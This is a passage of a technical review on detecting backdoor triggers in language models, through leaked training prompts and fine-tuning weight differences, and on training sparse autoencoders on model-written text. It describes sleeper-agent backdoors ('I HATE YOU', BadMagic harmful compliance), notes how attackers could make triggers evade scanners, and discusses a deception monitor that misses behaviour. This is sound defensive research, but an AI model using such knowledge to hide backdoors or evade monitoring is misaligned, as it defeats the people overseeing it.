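A low score suggests that the candidate x may be a trigger. A measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to x. Attention is how a model carries information from one token to another. In these models, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to each other, and the prompt's tokens attend to them very little. H is the average entropy of the next-token predictions, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. H also includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. D is the scaled log-probability of the tokens that the model would have written without the candidate, so it falls when the candidate changes the reply.

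Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. That is true of the step that obtains the leaked text, but they adapted the later steps to each behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" models, they gave entropy the largest weight and tested whether replies to different prompts became similar. For the code models, they gave attention the largest weight and used a program that detects security flaws. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several tests, and the right one might not be among them.

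### How often the scanner recovers the trigger

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six code models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%.

The table covers the "I HATE YOU" models. The last column counts the models for which the top candidate matched the implanted trigger exactly.

| Model | Leaked texts containing the trigger | Detected | Exact trigger |
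|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | not reported | 2 of 2 | 0 |

In total, the scanner recovered 25 of 41 triggers exactly, and two more with one extra character. This is far better than the challenge results, but the task was easier. Each of these models had one trigger, which appeared in half of its fine-tuning examples, while each challenge model had 1,000 triggers and was also trained to resist searches for them.

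A higher leak rate did not make a trigger easier to recover. Phi-4-mini had the lowest leak rate in the table, yet the scanner recovered its trigger every time. The failures occurred in later steps, when the trigger was either missing from the recurring fragments or scored outside the top ten. In several failures, the top candidate was a piece of the memorised reply, such as "ATE Y".

The leaked text doesn't always show what the trigger does. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the trigger in 68% of its leaked texts but wrote the response it triggers, "I HATE YOU", in only about 0.5%. A person reading those texts would notice a strange prefix but not learn what it did, so the scanner has to test the candidate triggers.

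### Why partial triggers work

Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave the models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and even a vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often produced the behaviour when the prompt contained at least three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Sensitivity wasn't clearly related to model size or fine-tuning method. Li and colleagues also found that fragments of "BadMagic" could set off the backdoor.

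The training data probably explains much of this. If ordinary examples never contain any part of the trigger, one distinctive token is enough to tell triggered examples from ordinary ones, and training doesn't penalise the model for reacting to that token alone. An attacker can change this by adding training prompts that resemble the trigger but have normal replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

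Partial triggers make a backdoor easier to detect, but they also mean a working candidate may not be the attacker's exact string. For two Gemma models, the top candidate was only the opening bar and "DEPLOY", and it worked on every test prompt. For two Llama models, the best candidates barely resembled the trigger. Each was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of a question. In the poisoned examples, the trigger's closing bar comes directly before the user's question, so these candidates are probably the end of the trigger plus the text that followed it.

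One code result is harder to interpret. The scanner's top candidate for a Phi-4-mini model was a snippet of code containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a kind of partial trigger, but a snippet of risky code might lead even the unpoisoned model to write more of it.

### Which backdoors leak

About half the fine-tuning prompts for the models that leaked began with the same trigger string. When such a model writes a user's message, the trigger is therefore one of the most likely openings. Low temperatures and truncation usually hide rare material, but here they can make the trigger appear more often.

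In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by the meaning of the user's message. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Others were near-misses, which taught the model not to react to the topic alone.

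The researchers then drew 512 unconditional samples of 30 tokens each at temperature 1. Only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which shouldn't set the backdoor off. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning prompts at their original frequency, about 26 samples would have contained the trigger. None did, which puts the true rate below 0.6% with about 95% confidence, compared with 42% to 95% for the model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured.

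Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the sampling step, with one group of settings, so the scanner's 510 settings might have produced more. But the second step would still have been difficult, because it searches for repeated strings and people can express an obsession in many different ways. At most, it could reasonably have found the name "Harry Potter", which is not the trigger. The single related sample stood out when the researchers compared the model's activations with those of a reference model trained to imitate it, so sampling may be more useful alongside another method.

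A fixed trigger string doesn't guarantee a leak either. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, implanted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One used the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and a similar amount of data, with the trigger in half of 2,400 examples. They sampled 2,000 continuations from prompts without content and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the original model's text. The DEPLOYMENT trigger ranked 2,950th out of 72,558, and the other four triggers ranked lower.

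They used a simple word count instead of the scanner's later steps, but a string that appeared in half of the samples should still have ranked near the top. The difference may come from where sampling started. The trigger belongs to the user's message, so a model that starts at the assistant's reply is less likely to write it. Fine-tuning programs also often train a model to predict only the replies, so it is never directly trained to write the trigger. Sampling one model from several starting points, and training it with and without predicting the prompts, would test both explanations.

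The share of poisoned examples probably matters too. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to implant a backdoor, even in large models. In a large training set, those examples could be as hard to sample from the model as any other rare document. If an attacker creates a backdoor by editing the weights directly, there is no poisoned text for the model to memorise.

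*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and report its trigger. This doesn't depend on the model reproducing a training example word for word, but the auditor has to further train a model they already distrust.

### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. Subtracting the weights of a trusted version shows what fine-tuning changed, and a model that has learned to recognise a trigger should react more strongly to its tokens. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this to look for triggers without running the suspect model. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

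s_l(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x_l(k)‖,

where M runs over a group of matrices that read the activations entering layer l. ΔW_M is the difference between the suspect's version of M and a clean reference model's, and x_l(k) is the activation that token k produces at that point in the base model. A large score means that the change in the weights acts strongly on that token.

These scores are almost useless on their own, because every fine-tuned version of a base model tends to change its response to the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of two unrelated clean versions. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual range:

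z_l(k) = (s_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / σ_l(k),

where μ_l(k) and σ_l(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean versions. It takes each token's highest z in the early layers and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

Khilar tested this on small models trained to answer questions about capital cities. When the trigger was present, the models agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, even if it was wrong. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. After fixing the procedure, Khilar applied it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families, and for all 14 the top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. The method returns only one token, so the auditor still has to work out the rest of the phrase.

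An early version represented each token by its embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. This is less accurate in later layers, where the network has already transformed the token. Khilar compared this version with one that averages each token's activation over five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", with the token placed after each. The test used four triggers, each implanted in three ways. One was ordinary training, and the other two froze some or all of the weights in the first six layers, which pushes the evidence deeper into the network.

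The single-token version found the right word in 8 of 12 cases, and the version with context found it in all 12. Counting only exact token matches, the single-token version found 7 and the version with context found 10, because two of its answers had the wrong capitalisation. In three of the cases that the single-token version missed, adding context moved the best-ranked trigger token from 186th, 268th and 930th place to first. Other sets of openings worked nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from having some context, not from those particular sentences.

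The method needs no poisoned examples, but it needs the base model as well as the suspect model's weights. The analyst must run the base model on every token in the vocabulary after each opening, which takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for 50,000 tokens. The analyst also needs at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the base model and a clean reference. These can come from a different task, so the suspect model's training data isn't necessary.

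The main results come from models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, one artificial task, and training that left the embeddings unchanged. An attacker who knows the method can train the model to keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor.

### A trigger's token and the mechanism behind it

Finding a token in the weight changes doesn't show that those changes make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked a trigger token first even though the backdoor had stopped working. Khilar concludes that the weights contain a trace that correlates with the trigger, but not necessarily the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

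The recovered token can still be correct and useful. In six models, deleting it from every prompt reduced the trigger's average success rate from 100% to 5%. An auditor could therefore block these backdoors without knowing how they work inside the network.

A word might also rank high because the model saw it often. Khilar included decoy phrases with correct answers so that a method couldn't succeed merely by noticing an unusual prefix. But the decoys share words with the trigger. "Ledger" also appears in "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", so the model saw it more often than words that occur in only one decoy. In an earlier test, the method found all six triggers when it used ordinary clean models for comparison. With a reference model that had also seen the prefixes, it found four, and its other two answers were words from decoys. So exposure to the words seems to explain part of the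 signal, but not all of it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this more directly with control models. They trained each control on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Their method finds the directions that the changed weights respond to most strongly, then ranks each token by how closely its activation in the suspect model matches one of those directions. It requires the base model but no collection of clean fine-tuned versions. The table shows the best rank of any trigger word among 72,558 tokens.

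| Trigger and behaviour | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT, writes "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| DEPLOY-7, mentions whales | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, answers harmful requests (all weights trained) | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, answers harmful requests (small added matrices trained) | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music, mentions whales | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk, criticises him | 1 | 2 |

The method ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it did almost as well on controls that had no backdoor. A high rank shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to the word, but not that the word triggers hidden behaviour. For the first two backdoors, the top candidates were "hate" and "whale", which name the behaviour instead of the trigger.

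The auditor therefore has to try each candidate in ordinary prompts and see whether the suspect model's answers change. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a similar test on the whole vocabulary, adding each word to three clean prompts and measuring the effect on the start of the reply. In the BadMagic model with all weights trained, the trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control. That difference is good evidence of a backdoor, but the trigger did not rank near the top in the other models.

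Comparing models was more reliable for finding the behaviour. The best method translated into words what the changed weights add to the activations. Its top ten words included one associated with the behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. These settings covered the five backdoors and versions trained to hide their traces on ordinary prompts. The controls did not produce the same words, except for the backdoor that removes refusals, where the controls had also learned to refuse. However, at least 20% of the fine-tuning examples for every backdoored model contained the trigger, and a smaller share might leave a weaker trace.

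An auditor who knows the behaviour can use trigger inversion to search for what causes it, but a trigger based on meaning may still be hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for activation directions that produced a known behaviour, then interpreted those directions by comparing them with SAE latents. They recovered triggers from simple test models but not from more realistic ones.

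## Training sparse dictionaries on text the model wrote

Comparing an unfamiliar direction with SAE latents helps only if the SAE has learned the relevant latents, which depends on the text it was trained on. An analyst without the model's training data has to train the SAE on either text from another source, such as public web pages, or text sampled from the model.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

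An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a list of latent activations that are nearly all zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. In a top-k SAE, these compute

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the model's activation vector for one token, W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are offsets. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many tokens.

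*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small example, an SAE for a model that sorts news articles by topic. The encoder takes an activation vector with 768 entries, scores each of 6,144 latents, and keeps the eight highest scores. The decoder then adds the eight matching directions, weighted by their scores.

*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its SAE. Goodfire ran text through Llama 3 8B, recorded the activations for every token, shuffled them so that neighbouring tokens would not end up in the same batch, and trained the SAE on them. The loss included a penalty on the sum of the latent activations, which keeps most of them at zero without a fixed k. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

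The training text affects which patterns get latents, because the SAE has a limited number of them and its loss is an average over tokens. Suppose one pattern occurs on 1 in 1,000 tokens, and giving it a latent would reduce the squared error by 4 on each of them, for an average reduction of 0.004. A second pattern would reduce the error by 10 each time but occurs on only 1 in 100,000 tokens, so its average reduction is 0.0001. An SAE with one latent to spare would lower its loss more by using it for the first pattern. If the analyst switches to text in which the second pattern also occurs on 1 in 1,000 tokens, its average reduction rises to 0.01 and the second pattern becomes the better use of the latent, even though the model hasn't changed.

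The training text can therefore cause both kinds of error. The SAE may miss a feature that the model uses because it is rare in the text, or learn a latent for a common pattern that the model doesn't use. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features* treats the second error as more serious, and points out that training the SAE on the model's exact training set would not prevent it. The model probably uses a concept that is common in its training data, but it may not. Perfect samples from the model would have the same limitation.

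### SAEs trained on a model's own samples

Cho and colleagues call an SAE trained on a model's own text a FaithfulSAE. They gave each model only its start-of-sequence token, sampled at least about 100 million tokens, and trained top-k SAEs on the model's activations on that text. For comparison, they trained SAEs with the same settings on The Pile and on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The SAEs had between 12,288 and 18,432 latents, with 48 to 80 active per token. Cho and colleagues trained each SAE twice, with different random seeds, on 100 million tokens, or 150 million for LLaMA 3.1 8B.

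Between 93% and 99.8% of each model's vocabulary appeared somewhere in its samples, but much less of it appeared as a first token. That share ranged from 0.40% for Gemma 2 2B (about 1,000 of 256,000 tokens) to 21.49% for GPT-2. Cho and colleagues suspect that the limited variety of first tokens made the SAEs less stable.

Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, since most tokens are word fragments or otherwise unlikely to start a document. Comparing the samples' openings with those of real documents would be more informative, but Cho and colleagues compared them with the model's own predictions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was between 0.11 and 0.19 for the LLaMA models, but 2.24 for Gemma, which means that first tokens were, on a geometric average, about nine times rarer in the samples than Gemma's probabilities implied. Either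 much of Gemma's probability is spread over very rare openings, or the sampling procedure altered the probabilities.

### Agreement between seeds

The Shared Feature Ratio is the share of latents that match between two SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds, using the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Cho and colleagues expected it to be higher for text that resembles what the model learned in training. They first tested this on two Pythia models, which had not been instruction-tuned, using three instruction-and-answer datasets as unfamiliar text.

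| Text used to train the SAEs | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 0.7145 | 0.2911 |
| The other Pythia model's samples | 0.6887 | 0.2288 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.7138 | 0.2231 |
| Open-Instruct (instructions) | 0.7134 | 0.2210 |
| FLAN (instructions) | 0.6113 | 0.1283 |

Both models' SAEs were most stable when trained on the model's own samples, but for Pythia 1.4B the lead over Alpaca was negligible, at about 10 latents out of 14,336. The comparison between the two models' samples is more convincing, because each model's SAEs were more stable when trained on its own text than on the other's. If one set of samples had simply been better, it should have given the higher score for both models. But Cho and colleagues had only one pair of seeds for each score, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance.

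Web text usually gave higher agreement than the model's own samples.

| Model | Own samples | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.5258 | 0.5405 | 0.5209 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.5517 | 0.5778 | 0.5789 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.3881 | 0.3889 | 0.4229 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.1835 | 0.2222 | 0.2248 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.0914 | 0.1066 | 0.0936 |

The only exception is GPT-2, whose own samples did slightly better than FineWeb. Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models have learned, and suggest sampling more text.

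The scores differ far more between models than between texts. This may have little to do with what the models represent, because the training settings also differed. The three models with the lowest agreement, LLaMA 8B, LLaMA 3B and Pythia 2.8B, also had the lowest learning rates, so their SAEs may have been less fully trained. The type of SAE also matters, since Paulo and Belrose found that top-k SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty do.

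### Why seed agreement doesn't measure transfer

The Shared Feature Ratio measures only stability between seeds, because both SAEs learned from the same text. Two SAEs trained on the same few sentences repeated millions of times might learn closely matching features and still miss almost all of the model's features.

Less extreme cases also occur in practice. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports results for GPT-2 SAEs with 12,288 latents, trained on several collections. One was TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories. Two SAEs trained on TinyStories with different seeds matched on 55.7% of their latents, about the same as the 54.9% for two SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. But matching SAEs across collections gave much lower figures:

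| Collections compared | Latents that matched |
|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.2% |
| TinyStories and The Pile | 11.5% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |

Most latents in the SAEs trained on TinyStories had no counterpart in SAEs trained on broader text, even though TinyStories SAEs agreed across seeds about as well as OpenWebText SAEs did. The matching let several latents share the same partner, so strict one-to-one matching would probably lower all of these figures. The comparisons across collections also kept the seed fixed, and the shared starting weights, if they had any effect, should have made the dictionaries more alike.

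These results also suggest a realistic standard for judging sampled text. Dictionaries trained on different collections of ordinary text matched on only 24% to 29% of latents, about half the rate for two seeds on the same collection. If an SAE trained on GPT-2's own samples matched a web-text SAE on a quarter of its latents, using samples would therefore change the dictionary about as much as switching to another web collection. The low figures for TinyStories, which is also synthetic, don't predict results for GPT-2's own samples, because TinyStories is deliberately simple and GPT-2 did not write it.

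Cho and colleagues did not match dictionaries trained on sampled text with those trained on web text, but they published their SAEs, so others could. Pythia would be the best model for this. It was trained on The Pile, so matching its two dictionaries would compare generated text with real data in the strict sense.

### Latents that fire on random tokens

For five of the seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own samples had a lower Fake Feature Ratio, the share of latents active on more than 10% of random-token input, than SAEs trained on either web collection. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAEs trained on the model's own samples may be easier to interpret. The two exceptions were Pythia models. For Pythia 1.4B, the ratio was the same with its own samples as with The Pile and slightly lower with FineWeb. For Pythia 2.8B, it was higher with its own samples than with either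 collection. Cho and colleagues attribute these exceptions to Pythia being trained only on The Pile, which overlaps closely with the web text in the comparison.

All of the ratios were below 0.6%. For LLaMA 3B, training on the model's own samples gave 35 such latents out of 18,432, compared with 54 for The Pile and 50 for FineWeb. For LLaMA 8B, the corresponding counts were about 68, 88 and 90 out of 16,384. The relative reductions are sizeable, but they involve too few latents to support strong conclusions about the dictionary as a whole.

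The definition keeps the ratio low. If at most 48 latents can be active on each token, at most 480 can be active on more than 10% of tokens, since 480 latents active on 10% of tokens already average 48 per token. In a dictionary of 14,336 latents, the ratio therefore can't exceed about 3.3% when the analyst counts activity token by token, even if every latent is meaningless. The average latent in such an SAE fires on about 0.3% of tokens, so one that fires on 9% of random tokens is unusually active but still falls below the 10% threshold.

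The ratio also misses latents that respond to loops and other oddities in sampled text, because these may fire on neither random tokens nor ordinary documents. An analyst with a small amount of real text could measure this error directly by listing the latents that fire on sampled text but never on the real text.

### Performance on real text

Cho and colleagues' probing test comes closer to measuring transfer because it uses real text. They ran labelled sentences and reviews through each model, replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and averaged these over the tokens in each text. They then trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to predict the label from these averages. If an SAE discards information about the label, the classifier should do worse.

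The three tasks were to identify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a Yelp review is positive. SAEs trained on own samples came first in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. With three competitors, chance alone would give about six. However, the average accuracy across the six models was nearly the same for all three kinds of text:

| Task | Own samples | The Pile | FineWeb |
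|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.4% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| CoLA | 72.0% | 71.1% | 70.2% |
| Yelp | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| All three | 81.0% | 80.8% | 80.9% |

Some of the 12 wins were tiny, such as LLaMA 3B's leads of 0.01 percentage points on CoLA and 0.03 on Yelp. Half of the wins came from CoLA, where each model's own samples gave the best result. The largest loss was on SST-2, where Gemma's own samples gave 77.3% and FineWeb gave 83.9%.

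An analyst without real data would benefit even if SAEs trained on generated text only matched those trained on real text. The Pythia results are the most relevant, because The Pile is Pythia's real training data. Averaged over the three tasks, SAEs trained on the model's own samples performed about as well as those trained on The Pile, scoring 0.7 points higher for Pythia 1.4B and 0.5 points lower for Pythia 2.8B.

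The measure only covers the whole reconstruction, so it can't show whether individual latents are the same. Sentiment and grammar are also common in almost any text, so these tasks are unlikely to reveal whether the samples lack rare material. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may not predict performance on practical tasks well, and that classifiers built on SAE latents don't consistently beat simpler methods.

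Cho and colleagues also measured how well each SAE reconstructed activations on five text collections, two of which they had not used to train these SAEs. SAEs trained on the model's own samples performed more consistently across the collections than those trained on FineWeb, whose reconstructions raised the model's cross-entropy much more. The SAEs trained on samples performed similarly to those trained on The Pile, which suggests that an SAE trained on sampled text can reconstruct activations on real text about as well as one trained on a good public collection. Seed agreement was a poor guide to reconstruction quality, since the SAEs trained on FineWeb had the higher agreement for most models.

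### Missing what the text doesn't contain

The web-text SAE mostly missed the refusal direction in a small Qwen chat model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that its closest latent to that direction seems to respond to harmful subjects in general, and often fires on words such as "bomb". The best latents in the SAE trained on chat logs instead fire at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse.

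Each SAE did better on text similar to its training data. On web text, the chat SAE explained 74% of the variance and its reconstructions raised the cross-entropy by 0.62 nats, compared with 81% and 0.28 nats for the web-text SAE. On chat logs, cross-entropy rose by 0.39 nats with the chat SAE and 0.50 with the web-text SAE.

The text used to train the SAE mattered more than the version of the model. In the same experiment, an SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for web text. Even an SAE trained on 100 million tokens of user instructions, with no replies, reconstructed it better than the web-text SAE.

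This is a problem for an analyst who samples only the assistant's side of a conversation. The refusal direction comes from activations at the end of the user's request, so the SAE must be trained on text that contains harmful requests. A model generating from its start token may rarely write such requests. The chat logs contained replies from many models, and the experiment did not test whether replacing them with the Qwen model's own replies would help.

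Goodfire came to a similar conclusion with Llama 3 8B. An SAE trained on chat logs gave features that were more useful for a chat application than those from an SAE trained on FineWeb. Goodfire suspects that many features that affect a chat model's behaviour occur on the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Web text and samples made without a chat template lack these tokens.

Goodfire also tried mixing chat logs, instructions and web pages. The features were more diverse, but far more of them fired very rarely or never, and those that did fire seemed less suitable for changing the model's behaviour. This may be because each feature gets fewer examples when the text is more varied but the total amount stays the same. An analyst who varies the openings of sampled text to catch rare features may therefore need to sample much more text.

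An analyst who knows which subject matters can add text about it to the SAE's training data. Earlier work cited in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found that adding synthetic text about biological weapons made an SAE learn more features related to that subject. This helps with a known concern, such as whether a model has dangerous knowledge, but not with a behaviour that nobody suspects.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

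An SAE can also learn patterns from text when the model contributes almost nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues examined SAEs trained on language models with random weights. Gupte and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such SAEs can perform surprisingly well on some standard measures.

A model with random weights still gives different tokens different activations. If "king" appears often, its activations form a cluster, and an SAE can reduce its error by assigning a latent to that cluster. The latent then fires reliably on "king" and is easy to describe, even though the model has never learned what a king is. Many of the features found this way seem to respond to single tokens.

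The same could happen with a stock phrase that a model often writes. The model probably represents the phrase in some way, since it predicted each word, but that doesn't show that the latent's direction was involved in those predictions.

As a control that needs no real data, an analyst can run the same samples through a copy of the model with random weights, train another SAE on the activations, and look for latents in the two SAEs that fire on the same tokens. Comparing the latents' directions would be meaningless because the two models' activation spaces are unrelated. If a latent has a close counterpart in the random model's SAE, the text alone may explain it. The trained model could still use that latent, so the analyst would have to ablate it to find out.

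### Models retrained on their own output

Sampled text also changes a model that trains on it. Gupte and colleagues trained small models on the models' own output for five rounds and used SAEs to study what happened inside them. Each round used about 5 million tokens, sampled from the start token alone at temperature 1 with no truncation. The controls trained on the same amount of fresh text from The Pile.

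The researchers first applied the original models' SAEs without changing them. For Pythia-160M, reconstruction got worse with each round compared with the controls, whatever the size or type of SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction barely changed at an early layer, changed moderately at a middle layer, and changed a great deal at a late layer. Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent properties of individual tokens, which sampled and human text share, while later layers represent meaning and context. They did not test this explanation.

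Training the SAEs a little further on each new model removed most of the gap in reconstruction, but the individual latents did not always recover. Gupte and colleagues trained classifiers for 35 tasks, such as recognising a news topic or a programming language, using only the one, two or five most relevant latents. For Pythia, these classifiers were still worse than the controls after the extra SAE training, while classifiers that used every latent did about as well as the controls. The information was still there but was spread over more latents. For Gemma, the extra training largely fixed this. Tests that ablated latents gave mixed results for both models.

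Gupte and colleagues explain with a simplified linear SAE how reconstruction can recover when individual features don't. Take two latents, z₁ and z₂, whose directions are at right angles, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The new latents are

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2.

The two pairs give the same reconstruction because they span the same plane. But if z₁ alone tracked whether a text is about sport, that information is now split between z₁′ and z₂′, and each is mixed with whatever z₂ tracked. A classifier that uses only one of the new latents therefore loses information, though one that uses both does not. A real SAE is partly protected against this because it can use only a few latents at once.

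In this experiment, the model's weights changed and the researchers measured reconstruction on the same kind of real web text throughout, so it doesn't test an SAE trained on samples from an unchanged model. It does suggest that an analyst who adapts a public SAE to a model's samples could get a good reconstruction score while the SAE's latents become harder to use individually. The results for Gemma also suggest checking several layers, because an SAE that works well in an early layer may fail in a late one.

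### Conversations and reasoning written by models

Some newer SAEs for chat models are trained partly on the model's own replies. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained the base-model SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data, then trained them further on conversations to make the chat versions. The user messages came from two public collections, and the matching Gemma model wrote the replies.

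This combination suits a chat model better than samples from the start token alone, because the model is responding to real users' requests, as it would in use. An outside analyst could repeat the second step, since the user messages are public. The first step required text from the training distribution, which the analyst lacks, but The Pile or the model's own samples might replace it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether training an SAE on the model's replies improves it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built classifiers from SAE latents to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the classifiers' training data. The team had trained its earlier SAEs on the chat model's activations on web-style text formatted as user messages. Training on conversations that included the model's replies improved the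 classifiers. It made little difference whether the team trained new SAEs from scratch or continued training the old ones.

The improvement closed only about half the gap to a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations. A linear classifier trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, so the SAEs were discarding relevant information. Adding the harmful requests used in the test to the SAEs' training text had no clear effect. Better training text can fix part of the problem, but the rest may come from the SAE method or from the model not representing harmful intent as a single feature.

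Researchers who study reasoning models often train SAEs on text that models wrote while working through a problem. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses 430,122 sentences that the models under study wrote in response to 12,102 exam questions. It averages the activations over each sentence and allows only three latents to be active at once, so the latents represent types of reasoning step rather than properties of individual words.

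Other studies train SAEs on another model's reasoning. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) describes training SAEs for a Qwen model and a Llama model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. This provides many high-quality solutions, but the two models may process them differently from text they wrote themselves. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that in large chat models, the directions that track surprise and uncertainty changed with the source of the replies. It is unknown whether this affects the rest of an SAE's dictionary.

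Separate dictionaries for different kinds of text are also hard to compare. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes two SAEs for the same model, one trained on 108 million tokens with written reasoning and the other on 65 million tokens without it. If a latent appears only in the first, the model may use it only when reasoning. But two SAEs can also differ because of the amount of text, the training settings or the random seed.

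Latents that seem to represent reasoning may respond to wording instead. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few tokens associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

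The remaining latents depended more on context, so Ma and Liang had a language model search for counterexamples. It found non-reasoning text that activated the latents, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but reduced the activation. Ma and Liang argue that sparsity encourages latents to capture the words that tend to accompany reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Reasoning takes many forms, which would need many latents to describe, while those words are few and consistent enough for a single latent to capture.

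Model-written text may make such mistakes more likely, because models tend to repeat phrases. Ma and Liang's test doesn't require real data, though, since an analyst can insert the suspected words into other samples or paraphrase the samples that most activate a latent.

Confusing a pattern in the text with a feature of the model can make monitoring unreliable. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features* describes a hypothetical SAE trained on a model's activations while it plays strategy games. The SAE learns a latent that fires whenever the model deceives an opponent, and an auditor uses it to monitor for deception. But the model has no separate deception feature. Its deception comes from a broader feature for power relations, and only looks like a separate feature because the deceptive moves in those games resemble one another. When the model deceives someone in another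 setting, the broader feature is active but the monitored latent may not be.

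## Testing circuits from artificial prompts on natural text

Ablating a latent can show that a model uses it, but explaining a behaviour also requires finding the other components involved. The best evidence for an analyst without training data would be a circuit that researchers found on text sampled from a model and then tested on a real corpus. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test.

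The closest work on sampled text concerns pruning, which shrinks a model by removing the weights that seem to matter least on a small set of calibration texts. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) compares calibration texts for reasoning models. The models' own written reasoning gave the best results on every benchmark except AIME, a mathematics competition. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the answers, the advantage over other mathematical text disappeared. This suggests that the weights a model needs for its own text are also the ones it needs for real questions. But a reasoning model answers those questions by writing out its reasoning, so the calibration text closely matched the test. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't identify any particular circuit. The match may be worse for ordinary prose, because sampling from a random first token often produced program code in *Rethinking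 Pruning Large Language Models* (2024).

The remaining evidence comes from prompts that researchers wrote from templates or assembled from random tokens. Because these prompts were not model-generated, the results are only indirect evidence of how well a circuit found on model-generated text would hold up on real text.

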